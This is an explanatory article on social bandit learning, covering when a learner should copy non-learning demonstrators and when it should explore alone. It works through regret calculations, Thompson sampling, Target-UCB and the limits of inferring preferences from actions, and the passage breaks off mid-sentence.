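# Learning from demonstrators that do not learn: when a social learner should follow others and when it should explore alone

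## What is the problem, and what does copying the wrong demonstrator cost?

Social learning means getting better at something partly by watching what others do. A newcomer to a town, for example, might choose a café by noticing which one fills up at lunch. In machine learning, a *social learner* is an agent that learns from the rewards of its own actions and also sees the actions of other agents. Any agent it can see is a *demonstrator*, whether or not that agent intends to teach.

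Much of the work in this area assumes that the demonstrator is skilled. Imitation learning, a popular approach in robotics, trains an agent to behave as much like an expert as possible, which works if there is an expert and it has been identified. The problem is harder when no expert has been identified and there may not be one. In the case considered here, the demonstrators follow fixed rules and never learn from their own results. They may be excellent, second-rate, random or reliably wrong, and the learner sees their actions but not their rewards. It must decide when to follow them and when to ignore them and explore alone. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) tested this case in an experiment called "Learning from non-learners".

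### Bandits, regret and learning alone

The standard setting for the question is the multi-armed bandit, named after "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms, each of which pays out at random around an average the gambler doesn't know. Every pull brings in some money and some information. The gambler may miss a better arm by sticking with the one that has paid best so far, but gives up money by continuing to try the others. The same dilemma arises in choosing which advertisement to show on a website or which treatment to give the next patient in a clinical trial.

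In the simplest version each pull pays either 1 or 0, so an arm's average reward is just its chance of paying 1. The *gap* of an arm is the difference between the best arm's average and its own. *Regret* is the expected reward that the learner has lost, over all trials so far, by not always pulling the best arm:

regret after T trials = sum over all arms of (gap of the arm × expected number of pulls of that arm)

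Each pull adds the chosen arm's gap to the regret, whatever reward the pull happens to give. A lucky win on a bad arm therefore still adds that arm's full gap, and an unrewarded pull of the best arm adds no regret.

*Solo learning*, which means choosing from one's own rewards alone, already has good methods. Two of them matter here.

UCB (upper confidence bound) pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for arms with fewer pulls. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) introduced UCB1, in which the bonus is √(2 ln n / m), where n is the total number of pulls so far and m is the number of pulls of that arm.

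Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, picks each arm with a probability equal to the learner's current belief that the arm is the best. To do this, the learner draws one possible average reward at random from its belief about each arm, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 and 1, the belief about an arm is a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible averages, and the learner updates it by counting wins and losses. A learner that starts by treating all averages as equally likely holds the belief Beta(wins + 1, losses + 1).

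An example from Russo and colleagues shows the difference between the two. A learner has won 600 of 1,000 pulls on arm A, 400 of 1,000 on arm B, and two of only five on arm C. A greedy learner keeps pulling A. UCB1 scores A at 0.6 + 0.12, B at 0.4 + 0.12 and C at 0.4 + 1.74, so it pulls C next. Thompson sampling pulls A with probability 0.82, C with probability 0.18 and B almost never. These probabilities seem about right, because B is almost certainly worse than A and pulling it again would be a waste, while after only five pulls there is still a real chance that C is the best arm.

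Mirzaei and colleagues first compared these methods without demonstrators. Thompson sampling did best on all three bandit tasks, so it is the solo learner that a social learner has to beat.

### Watching agents whose rewards stay hidden

The social version adds other agents who pull arms of the same bandit. On every trial the social learner sees only which arm each of them pulled, not their rewards, beliefs or goals. The others follow their own policies (a *policy* is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses each action) and have no incentive to teach. Mirzaei and colleagues have in mind settings such as AI tutors that each work with one student. A tutor could see what other tutors do but not their students' results, and the students might want quite different things.

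A *non-learner* is a demonstrator whose way of choosing does not respond to the rewards it receives. The experiment uses four basic types:

- The *optimal demonstrator* always takes the best arm.
- The *sub-optimal demonstrator* always takes the second-best arm.
- The *random demonstrator* picks every arm with equal probability.
- The *opponent* always takes the worst arm.

A mixed type, the P-optimal demonstrator, takes the best arm with probability P and otherwise picks at random. Because a random pick is sometimes the best arm, a demonstrator with P = 0.5 and ten arms takes the best arm 55% of the time. P can also change on a schedule. In one test, Mirzaei and colleagues used a demonstrator whose P started at 1 and fell by 0.001 per trial, so that it was choosing at random by trial 1,000, and a second whose P rose from 0 to 1 at the same rate. Both still count as non-learners because their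 schedules do not depend on rewards.

"Best" and "worst" in these definitions refer to the social learner's own rewards, so an opponent can be competent and have no hostility toward the learner. If an agent's rewards rank the arms in the reverse order, it is an opponent to the social learner even though it always pulls the arm that is best for itself. Similarly, a recommender system that has perfectly learned one customer's love of horror films would be an opponent to a system serving somebody who can't stand them. The word "expert" therefore means little unless we know whose task the expert is good at. If an expert's task has nothing to do with the learner's, its favourite arm might be any of the ten, and following it is on average exactly as bad as following the random demonstrator.

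### What blind copying costs

The reference task is the ten-armed bandit that Mirzaei and colleagues use for most of their comparisons. The arms have average rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The table shows the expected loss for a learner that copies one demonstrator on every trial. These losses are calculated from the ten averages and are not experimental results from Mirzaei and colleagues.

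| Demonstrator | Average reward when copied | Loss per trial | Loss over 200 trials | Loss over 2,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sub-optimal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 40 | 400 |
| P-optimal, P = 0.5 | 0.645 | 0.255 | 51 | 510 |
| Random | 0.39 | 0.51 | 102 | 1,020 |
| Opponent | 0.05 | 0.85 | 170 | 1,700 |

The maximum expected earnings over 2,000 trials are 1,800, so a learner who follows the opponent ends up with about 100. The sub-optimal demonstrator is better to copy than a half-reliable mixed one, and the mixed type becomes the better choice only when P exceeds roughly 0.61.

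These numbers need something to stand next to, namely what a good solo learner loses on the same task. The usual yardstick is a result that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985. For rewards of 0 and 1, as *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) sets it out, regret divided by ln T cannot in the long run fall below

sum over all inferior arms of gap / kl(arm's average, best average)

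where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The kl term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how easily data tell an arm with average p from one with average q. For the second-best arm, kl(0.7, 0.9) is about 0.154, and 0.2 / 0.154 gives 1.3. The worst arm contributes only 0.43, because although each pull of it is expensive, a handful of pulls is enough to rule it out.

The nine inferior arms together contribute about 6.2, so the asymptotic rate is about 6.2 × ln T. At T = 2,000 that is roughly 47, again calculated from the ten averages rather than measured. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012) proved in *Thompson Sampling* that Thompson sampling, a practical method, reaches this rate as T grows when rewards are 0 or 1.

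The figure of 47 gives only a rough scale, because the Lai-Robbins result describes the limit of very large T and is not a finite-time bound. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, showed how regret grows before that limit. At first the learner can't tell the arms apart, so it pulls them more or less evenly and loses reward at a nearly constant rate. After a transition, regret grows logarithmically in a last phase, which many applications never reach. They ran Thompson sampling on a six-armed bandit whose best arm gave a reward 5% of the time, and its regret stayed well below the Lai-Robbins bound at every horizon they plotted. Regret on the reference task could therefore be above or below 47.

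Some regret bounds hold at every T, but they can be very loose. Auer and colleagues proved one for UCB1 that comes to about 1,220 on the reference task at 2,000 trials, which is more than the expected regret from choosing arms uniformly at random. The theorem is correct and UCB1 is a sensible method, but the worst-case bound is a poor estimate of its actual regret at this horizon.

Even if the solo loss of 47 were off by a factor of two, it would still be far smaller than the 1,700 lost by copying an opponent. A perfect demonstrator can save the learner at most what it would have lost alone, which is a few dozen units of reward. Copying the optimal demonstrator loses 0, which does not contradict Lai and Robbins because their result covers learners that have only their own rewards to learn from. The loss from copying a bad demonstrator has no such limit and grows with every trial. If the learner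 knows that its demonstrator is either optimal or an opponent, and would lose 47 alone, copying blindly for 2,000 trials is the better bet only if it is more than 97% sure that the demonstrator is optimal. If all four basic types are equally likely, blind copying loses 780 on average.

Copying can still be a good idea, depending on the horizon and the task. On the reference task, a solo learner with no experience has to guess, and a guess loses 0.51 on average. Copying the sub-optimal demonstrator loses 0.2 from the first trial, so it is better at first. In the hardest of the three tasks that Mirzaei and colleagues use, the top two arms have average rewards of 0.9 and 0.85. A learner who always copies the sub-optimal demonstrator loses only 100 over 2,000 trials, while the Lai-Robbins figure rises to about 88 because arms that are so close together take many more pulls to tell apart. Copying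 without exploring is a reasonable choice on that task.

### What a social learner has to do

A good social learner has to detect which demonstrators are informative, use them, and lose little when nobody is.

Help is most useful in the early trials, when a solo learner loses reward at close to its full rate. But nobody has told the learner which agents are good, so it can judge them only against its own experience, and early on it has hardly any. Mirzaei and colleagues point out that such judgements can fail in both directions, with the learner ignoring useful agents or trusting bad ones. Behaviour alone doesn't show which is which, because the optimal demonstrator and the opponent each pull a single arm on every trial. A learner that is slow to detect the opponent loses 85 units of reward for every hundred trials it spends copying it.

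Using good information is a separate skill, and an agent can lack it even if it copies only good arms. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, tested groups of ten agents on a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. Their setting is easier than the one above because the peers also learn and an observer sees the payoff as well as the arm. A simple algorithm that applied the UCB rule twice, first to choose whom to watch and then to choose an arm, earned about 26 more units of reward per agent than solo UCB. Agents run by language models benefited much less. Being able to watch peers changed total reward by +1.5% for Qwen3-14B, +4.0% for Ministral-3-14B and −20.7% for GPT-OSS-20B.

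The problem was that once the agents could see decent arms, they crowded onto them and stopped trying the rest. Bad role models were not the cause, since in 93.2% of comparable pulls, the arm that a GPT-OSS agent copied had a higher average than the best arm it had found alone. Qwen agents also sometimes used their whole token budget deliberating over whether and whom to watch, and had no tokens left to pull an arm.

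Blind copying fails the last requirement most badly. If the only other agent is random or an opponent, a social learner can reasonably aim to do about as well as it would have done alone, apart from a small loss while it finds out that the other agent isn't worth following. It must therefore be able to learn alone at any point. The free-energy method of Mirzaei and colleagues allows this by including the learner itself among the agents it might follow.

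## What can the learner tell from actions alone?

Suppose a social learner with no experience of the reference task watches one demonstrator pull arm 7 on every trial. The arm numbers carry no information, so arm 7 could be any of the ten. The learner knows that the demonstrator is one of the four basic types and considers each equally likely.

### What repetition rules out

The learner can apply Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each type by the likelihood, the chance that a demonstrator of that type would take these actions, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

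The first pull doesn't help. Arm 7 has a one-in-ten chance of being the best arm, and the same chance of being the second-best or the worst. A random demonstrator also picks it one time in ten, so all four likelihoods are equal. After that, each repeat has probability 1 under the three consistent types and 1/10 under the random type. The likelihood of the random type therefore shrinks by a factor of ten with every repeat after the first pull:

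probability of the random type after n pulls of one arm = 1 / (1 + 3 × 10ⁿ⁻¹)

| Pulls of arm 7 seen | Random | Optimal | Sub-optimal | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 33.2% | 33.2% | 33.2% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

If a demonstrator changes arm even once, the learner can rule out all three consistent types. A random demonstrator changes arm on its second pull nine times out of ten. So the learner can tell a random demonstrator from a consistent one in three or four trials, without pulling an arm itself.

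The other three types fit the demonstrator's actions equally well, and watching four thousand pulls instead of four would not separate them. If they are equally likely, arm 7 is worth (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.05)/3 = 0.55 on average, against 0.39 for an arm picked at random, so it is a sensible first arm to try. But this advantage comes entirely from the prior, under which two of the three consistent types choose good arms. If the learner thinks the demonstrator is an opponent with probability above about 55%, and splits the rest evenly between the optimal and sub-optimal types, arm 7 is worth less on average than a random arm.

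Noisy demonstrators leave the same ambiguity. If a demonstrator pulls arm 7 about 55% of the time and each other arm about 5% of the time, the learner can work out that the demonstrator follows a fixed preference half the time and picks at random otherwise, but not whether it prefers the best arm or the worst.

### Why more watching doesn't help

This tie is a small case of a general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

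They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. At least three explanations therefore fit the demonstrator at arm 7 perfectly: it likes arm 7 most and chooses what it likes, it likes arm 7 least and chooses what it dislikes, or it wants nothing and pulls arm 7 anyway. More observation can't separate these, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

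Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help a learner choose between an agent and its exact opposite. A program describing a rational agent can be turned into one describing its opposite by putting a minus sign on the reward function and another on the planner. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and in any reasonable programming language the second program is barely longer than the first.

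They also argue that the true description of a human being is more complex than some absurd descriptions that fit the behaviour equally well. This is a conjecture, and it's open to doubt because the true description could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The result about opposites is the one that matters here, and it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

In their poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand and loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, based on the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think his confidence suggests that she will. The two goals are exact negatives of each other in this hand, but both lead her to call.

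This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what Alice will do next, because the reversed explanation makes the same predictions as the original. Similarly, after seeing four pulls of arm 7, the social learner can predict the fifth almost perfectly and still have no idea whether to copy it.

The social learner's problem is harder than theirs in one respect, because knowing what the demonstrator wants isn't enough. A rational demonstrator that prefers arm 7 may still be an opponent to the learner. But the problem is also easier, because the learner cares about its own rewards, which it can measure, and doesn't have to work out what anyone else wants.

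### Breaking the tie by pulling the arm

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some "normative assumptions" about what agents want or how they fall short, and that people must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Another option is to collect behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a model on examples of behaviour paired with the correct rewards, so that it learns what each kind of behaviour indicates about rewards and nobody has to assume that the behaviour is sensible. This works if new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. A non-learner meets that condition unusually well because its rule never responds to results. If the learner reliably establishes once that an opponent always takes the worst arm, that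 finding stays valid for as long as the learner watches that opponent.

Crowd-labelling projects, which pay many people to label data, have the same problem and solve it in much the same way. Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2016), in *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, distinguish good labellers, random ones and malicious ones, who work out the right answer and then give the wrong one. (Some of the "malicious" ones have simply misunderstood the instructions.) An expert labels a small sample of items, and each worker gets a score based on that sample:

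score = (share correct − share wrong) × (1 − entropy)

Entropy here measures how uncertain it is whether the worker's next answer will be correct. It is highest for a worker who is right half the time and zero for one who is always right or always wrong. The worker's score is 1 if they are perfect, 0 if they guess at random and −1 if they are perfectly malicious. With two possible labels, the method flips the malicious worker's answers and gives them as much weight as a good worker's.

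For the social learner, a pull of arm 7 serves as the expert's answer. Suppose the learner knows that the possible averages are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.05 and needs only to find out which belongs to arm 7. An unrewarded pull multiplies the odds of 0.05 over 0.9 by 0.95/0.1 = 9.5, so two unrewarded pulls put the odds at about 90 to 1 against arm 7 being the best. Evidence against 0.9 builds up much more slowly if the true average is 0.7. An unrewarded pull multiplies the odds of 0.7 over 0.9 by 3, but a rewarded pull multiplies them by 7/9, and 70% of pulls are rewarded. A typical run of 20 pulls, with 14 rewards and 6 failures, gives odds of 3⁶ × (7/9)¹⁴, or about 22 to 1, in favour of 0.7.

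The number of pulls needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is roughly ln 20 divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true average and the false one, though individual runs can take more or fewer.

| Arm 7's true average | Average to rule out | Pulls for 20-to-1 odds | Regret from those pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (opponent) | 0.9 | about 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 (sub-optimal) | 0.9 | about 20 | 4 |
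| 0.9 (optimal) | 0.05 | about 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 (optimal) | 0.7 | about 26 | 0 |

These losses are tiny compared with the 1,700 lost by copying an opponent for 2,000 trials, and small compared with the roughly 47 lost by learning alone. The learner identifies the most harmful demonstrator soonest, and the one it takes longest to identify does the least harm per trial. If the learner had already won four of five pulls of arm 7, it could dismiss the opponent as soon as it saw the demonstrator's choice, but the optimal and sub-optimal types would still be almost equally likely.

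A real learner doesn't start with a list of possible averages, which makes the sub-optimal demonstrator's arm much harder to reject. An arm with an average reward of 0.7 would be the best in many bandits, so the learner can pull it a thousand times, measure its average precisely and still not know that it is second-best. To find that out, the learner has to find the one better arm among the other nine, which it reaches fifth on average if it tries them in random order. It then needs about 30 pulls of each of the two arms before the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 is twice its standard error. The opponent's arm is much easier to reject, because the first alternative the learner tries will be better.

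A decent demonstrator can mislead the learner because the arm it chooses looks good in every test the learner can run on that arm alone. The learner can discover that this arm isn't the best only by exploring on its own.

### What each type is worth once the learner knows it

Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's type. The information in a demonstrator's choice can then be measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely candidates for the best arm. With ten candidates, the learner needs log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to identify the best arm. An optimal demonstrator provides all 3.32 bits in a single pull. An opponent or a sub-optimal demonstrator rules out only one candidate, which provides log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits. A random demonstrator provides 0 bits. After the first pull, further pulls by a consistent demonstrator add no information.

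If the learner knows only that the demonstrator is one of the three consistent types, each equally likely, arm 7 has a one-in-three chance of being the best and the choice gives the learner 0.29 bits. The learner therefore loses more than 90% of the information it would get from the choice if it knew the demonstrator was optimal.

The number of arms matters a great deal for opponents:

| Number of arms | Bits from a known optimal demonstrator | Bits from a known opponent |
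|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 25 | 4.64 | 0.06 |

With two arms, a known opponent is as useful as an expert, because the learner can choose the other arm. This is why flipping malicious labels works well when there are only two labels. The second-best of two arms is also the worst, so in this case the sub-optimal demonstrator and the opponent are the same agent, as Mirzaei and colleagues note when they test their method on two-armed tasks.

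Their method does not use what an opponent reveals about which arms to avoid, though they suggest this as an extension. A learner probably loses little reward from this omission on the reference task, because by the Lai-Robbins calculation the worst arm accounts for only about 3 of the 47 units of reward that a solo learner loses over 2,000 trials.

Bits of information about the best arm, however, don't fully measure how useful a demonstrator is. The opponent and the sub-optimal demonstrator each provide 0.15 bits, but a learner that knows it is watching an opponent can only avoid one arm and guess among the rest, which earns 0.43 on average. If it knows it is watching a sub-optimal demonstrator, it can earn 0.7 per trial from the start and look for a better arm whenever it chooses.

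*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower bound on the information needed by a robot that sees which arms a person chooses but never sees a reward. For the robot to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, the person's actions must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which of the N arms is best. For ten arms and a 5% error rate, that is about 2.2 bits. An opponent's actions carry only 0.15 bits, which is far too little however long the robot watches. A social learner can get the missing information only by pulling arms itself.

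A learner can eventually identify the best arm by watching a noisy expert. The first pull by a P-optimal demonstrator with P = 0.5 supplies about 0.9 bits, and later pulls add more as the best arm gradually stands out as the most frequent. Chan and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator chooses each arm with a fixed probability and the best arm most often, a learner that always takes the demonstrator's most frequent arm has a finite total regret over any number of trials. Their formula gives at most 19 units for this demonstrator on the reference task, whereas copying it pull by pull loses 510 units over 2,000 trials. But the guarantee depends on knowing that the demonstrator's favourite arm is the best one. If the demonstrator were an equally noisy opponent, the learner would settle on the worst arm and lose 0.85 per trial from then on.

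### Demonstrators that are still learning

A social learner can infer more from a demonstrator that learns from its own rewards than from one that does not, because the learning demonstrator's early choices depend on how good the arms are. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) call inferring the rewards from such choices the "inverse bandit" problem. The longer the demonstrator takes to stop choosing a worse arm, the closer that arm is to the best one, whereas an optimal demonstrator's choices show only that the other arms are worse.

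The clearest example is successive elimination, an algorithm that pulls every remaining arm in turn and drops an arm once its average falls below the leader's by at least twice a margin of error. The margin is √(2 ln T / m), where T is the number of trials planned and m is the number of times the algorithm has pulled each remaining arm. When the demonstrator stops pulling an arm, an observer who knows this rule can infer that the arm's gap behind the leader must be about twice the margin at that moment.

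On the reference task with T = 2,000, if sample averages matched the true averages, the demonstrator would drop the worst arm after about 84 pulls and the arm paying 0.4 after about 243. The observer could use those two counts to recover the gaps of 0.85 and 0.5 without seeing any rewards. It would have to wait longer to tell the best four arms apart, because the demonstrator would still be pulling them in turn at the end of the 2,000 trials.

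Guo and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any such method can do. For rewards of 0 and 1, and arms with averages between 0.25 and 0.75, take any arm that isn't the best. Whatever method the observer uses, there are two bandits such that its expected error in estimating that arm's average, on at least one of them, is no smaller than

(1/16) × min(1/√n, 1)

where n is the expected number of times that the demonstrator pulls the arm in the first of the two. Some averages on the reference task lie outside the range that the theorem covers, but the principle is general. The actions can't tell the observer more about an arm than the demonstrator found out by pulling it. For upper-confidence-bound and successive-elimination demonstrators, Guo and colleagues gave estimators that come close to this limit, matching it up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

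Because of this limit, an observer learns little about bad arms from an efficient learner, which pulls a bad arm a number of times proportional to ln T. Halving the observer's minimum error takes four times as many pulls, so the number of trials would have to rise from 2,000 to 2,000⁴, or 16 trillion. A demonstrator that explores more teaches the observer more but earns less reward. A consistent non-learner never pulls the other arms, so n is zero and the bound stays at 1/16 however many trials the observer watches.

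A demonstrator's exploration must also depend on rewards if an observer is to infer them from its actions. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of a demonstrator that pulls arms at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one with the highest average. It does learn, but the length of its exploration does not depend on the gaps between the arms' rewards, so its actions reveal which arm it finally prefers but not how much the arms differ. The choices of a P-optimal non-learner whose P rises on a schedule also become steadily more consistent, as a learner's would. An observer who mistook it for a learner would infer gaps from a pattern that carries no information about them.

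The opposite mistake, treating a learner as a near-expert, is also harmful. Chan and colleagues simulated people using five learning strategies on a four-armed bandit and had an observer use their first five choices to estimate each arm's reward. When the observer assumed that the person already knew the best arm and only occasionally chose another, its estimates for three of the five strategies were worse than if it had ignored the choices. When it used the correct model of each strategy, the choices improved its estimates for all five.

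One of those strategies, win-stay-lose-shift, shows that a demonstrator can play poorly and still be informative. It keeps the same arm after a reward and switches at random after a failure, so it never settles on the best arm. But each choice reveals whether the previous pull was rewarded. A robot that decides which arm the pair actually pulls can therefore reconstruct every reward and run any bandit algorithm. In simulations of 50 rounds, the assisted pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy playing alone.

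These methods all require the observer to know the demonstrator's algorithm. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) relaxes this requirement and instead aims to recover the gaps that the demonstrator currently believes in, which may be wrong. It considers demonstrators that choose much as Thompson sampling does. For a broad family of these, an observer who knows the probability of each choice can calculate the believed gaps from those probabilities.

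The conversion becomes unstable as the demonstrator settles on one arm. Once an arm's probability is close to zero, very different beliefs about it produce nearly the same behaviour, so a small error in the estimated probability becomes a large error in the gap. Petriconi and colleagues study two conversions. With the one that uses the normal curve, the same small error in probability produces an error in the gap about 14 times as large when the arm's probability is 1% as when it is 40%. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the chosen arm and the demonstrator's favourite both have a substantial probability, and such rounds become rare as learning proceeds.

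The probabilities are also hard to estimate, since a single action doesn't reveal the distribution behind it. In one experiment, the demonstrator kept its probabilities fixed for batches of 500 to 2,000 pulls so that the observer could estimate them from frequencies. A social learner with 2,000 trials in total can't wait that long. Even if it could, it couldn't work out the reward gaps between arms by watching an optimal non-learner, which chooses the same arm with probability 1 from the first trial. That behaviour fits every set of gaps in which that arm is best equally well.

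## Is it enough to explore the actions that others choose often?

A social learner could use popularity to decide which arms to try, without working out what type of demonstrator it is watching. The first algorithms for this setting do this. They work well if the demonstrator pulls the best arm reasonably often, but they can fail permanently if the demonstrator never pulls it.

### Copying the most popular arm

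The simplest rule of this kind is to pull the arm that the demonstrator pulls most often. Chan and colleagues showed that this works with a noisy expert. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, call the rule CountGreedy. They proved that its total regret stays below a constant if the demonstrator is good enough. Specifically, the chance that the demonstrator's average loss over T trials reaches any fixed amount, however small, must fall faster than 1/T.

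CountGreedy picks a wrong arm only if the demonstrator has pulled the best arm in at most half of the trials so far. In that case, luck aside, the demonstrator has lost an average of at least half the smallest gap per trial. If the probability of such a large loss falls fast enough over time, the copier's expected number of mistakes is finite. A demonstrator running UCB meets this condition, so a copier that sees only its choices can do better in the long run than any solo learner.

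Of the four basic non-learners, only the optimal demonstrator meets the condition, because the other three keep losing reward at a constant rate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the noisy expert fails it and exploring the actions that expert often chooses is still enough.

A demonstrator's low average regret doesn't guarantee that a learner who copies it will have constant regret. Jung and colleagues describe a demonstrator that plays in blocks, each three times as long as the last. In the block that starts at trial 3ʲ, it gives up with probability 1/3ʲ and pulls the arm with the lowest average throughout. Otherwise it plays UCB. Giving up is so rare that the demonstrator's expected regret stays logarithmic. But when it gives up, the bad arm becomes its most frequent one, and CountGreedy then pulls that arm for at least 3ʲ trials. Jung and colleagues say that CountGreedy's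 regret grows linearly, but their sum leaves out the 1/3ʲ chance of giving up. With that factor included, regret grows at least logarithmically, which still rules out constant regret.

The bigger assumption is that the demonstrator and the learner want the same thing. Jung and colleagues also proved a lower bound on regret without this assumption, using an example with two arms. One arm always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 or −1. In one world, the risky arm usually gives −1 and the demonstrator has the same tastes as the learner. In the other, it usually gives 1 and the demonstrator's tastes are reversed. The demonstrator's own rewards follow the same distribution in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, but copying it helps the learner in the first and hurts it in the second. A learner that doesn't know the demonstrator's tastes must have a regret of at least (ln(T/12)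 + 1)/2 in one of the two worlds, even if it can see the demonstrator's rewards. This bound grows logarithmically with T, as a solo learner's regret does.

### Target-UCB

A more careful rule uses the demonstrator's choices to decide where to explore and the learner's own rewards to decide what to keep. Lupu and Precup (2018), in *Imitation Upper Confidence Bound for Bandits on a Graph*, had adapted UCB to networks of learners that see only each other's actions. Later that year Lupu, Durand and Precup (2018), in *Leveraging Observational Learning for Exploration in Bandits*, introduced Target-UCB, in which the "target" is the demonstrator. The learner pulls each arm once and after that always pulls the arm with the highest score:

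score = average reward so far + √(C ln t / N) × √(max(M − N, 0) / M)

Here t is the current trial, N is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm, M is the number of times the demonstrator has, and C is a constant greater than 3/2. The first square root is an ordinary UCB bonus. The second is a discount between 0 and 1 that depends on how much more often the demonstrator has pulled the arm than the learner has.

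Suppose that at trial 100 the learner has pulled an arm 10 times, and C = 2. The ordinary bonus would be 0.96. If the demonstrator has pulled the arm 40 times, the learner's bonus is 0.83, and if the demonstrator has pulled it 12 times, the bonus is 0.39. If the demonstrator has pulled it 10 times or fewer, there is no bonus, and the learner judges the arm only by its average. An arm that the demonstrator never pulls never gets a bonus.

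When M is greater than N, the two square roots combine into √(C ln t × (1/N − 1/M)). The bonus therefore shrinks as the learner catches up with the demonstrator, and the learner gradually relies more on its own experience.

| Demonstrator | Arms that can get a bonus | What the best arm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Best arm only | A bonus throughout |
| Sub-optimal | Second-best arm only | One compulsory pull, then no bonus |
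| Random | All arms | A bonus until the learner has pulled it as often as the demonstrator |
| Opponent | Worst arm only | One compulsory pull, then no bonus |

With an optimal demonstrator, this works very well. On the reference task, the compulsory first pulls lose 5.1 units of reward, which is the sum of the nine gaps. An inferior arm that gives a reward on its first pull has an average of 1, so the learner will return to it, usually until it first fails. These extra pulls lose about 2.4 more units. The total loss is between 7 and 8 units, compared with roughly 47 for learning alone over 2,000 trials. Copying blindly would lose nothing here, so the whole loss comes from checking the other arms.

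### What the guarantee covers

Lupu and colleagues proved that Target-UCB has logarithmic regret on a bandit with two arms and rewards between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that, from some trial onwards, the demonstrator has pulled the best arm at least

(C / (C − 3/2)) × 6 ln t / gap²

times, and that its pulls of the best arm are at least α/(1 − α) times its pulls of the other arm, for some α above zero. With two arms, this second requirement means that at least a share α of its pulls go to the best arm. They summarise the result by writing that the learner will achieve logarithmic regret "unless the target is 100% wrong".

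The sub-optimal demonstrator and the opponent never pull the best arm, so the guarantee covers neither of them. It does cover a random demonstrator on two arms, because that demonstrator pulls the best arm about half the time.

The logarithmic guarantee also involves large numbers. For a demonstrator that is usually wrong, the theorem's main term is proportional to (1 + √2 + √((1 − α)/α))², which makes the guaranteed bound about 100 times weaker at α = 0.001 than at α = 0.5. The demonstrator must also have pulled the best arm 2,400 × ln t times when C = 2 and the gap is 0.1. A demonstrator that chooses the best arm 90% of the time reaches that level after about 27,000 trials, and one that chooses it 0.1% of the time needs about 42 million.

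Lupu, Durand and Precup (2019) state in a follow-up, *Leveraging Observations in Bandits*, that their method keeps a logarithmic bound "even in the presence of a very poor target". They add that the targets in their experiments satisfy the theoretical assumptions with high probability, so the quality of the demonstrator still matters. "Very poor" can reasonably describe a demonstrator that pulls the best arm once in a thousand trials, but not one that never pulls it, at least for the 2018 formula, because regret can then grow in proportion to the number of trials.

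### How an opponent hides the best arm

Suppose the only demonstrator on the reference task is an opponent. After the ten compulsory pulls, the opponent has pulled the worst arm ten times and no other arm, so only the worst arm has a bonus.

The best arm's first pull gives no reward with probability 0.1. When this happens, the arm's score is exactly 0, and only another pull could raise it. The worst arm's score is always above 0, because the learner started nine pulls behind the opponent on that arm and can never catch up. So the learner never pulls the best arm again. Ordinary UCB would recover quickly from the same result, since an arm with a single pull has a bonus of more than 2 by trial 11.

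Every other arm except the worst also disappears in this way if it fails on its first pull. The learner is left with the worst arm and any others that succeeded on their first pull. Even if it always pulled the best remaining arm, the expected loss from these cases would be 0.026 per trial, averaged over all runs. That comes to 51 units over 2,000 trials and about 2,600 over 100,000. The Lai-Robbins figure for a solo learner rises only from 47 to 71 over the same range.

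These are minimum losses. They leave out the pulls that the learner wastes on the worst arm because of its bonus. If sample averages match the true ones and the learner has found the best arm, it stops pulling an inferior arm when
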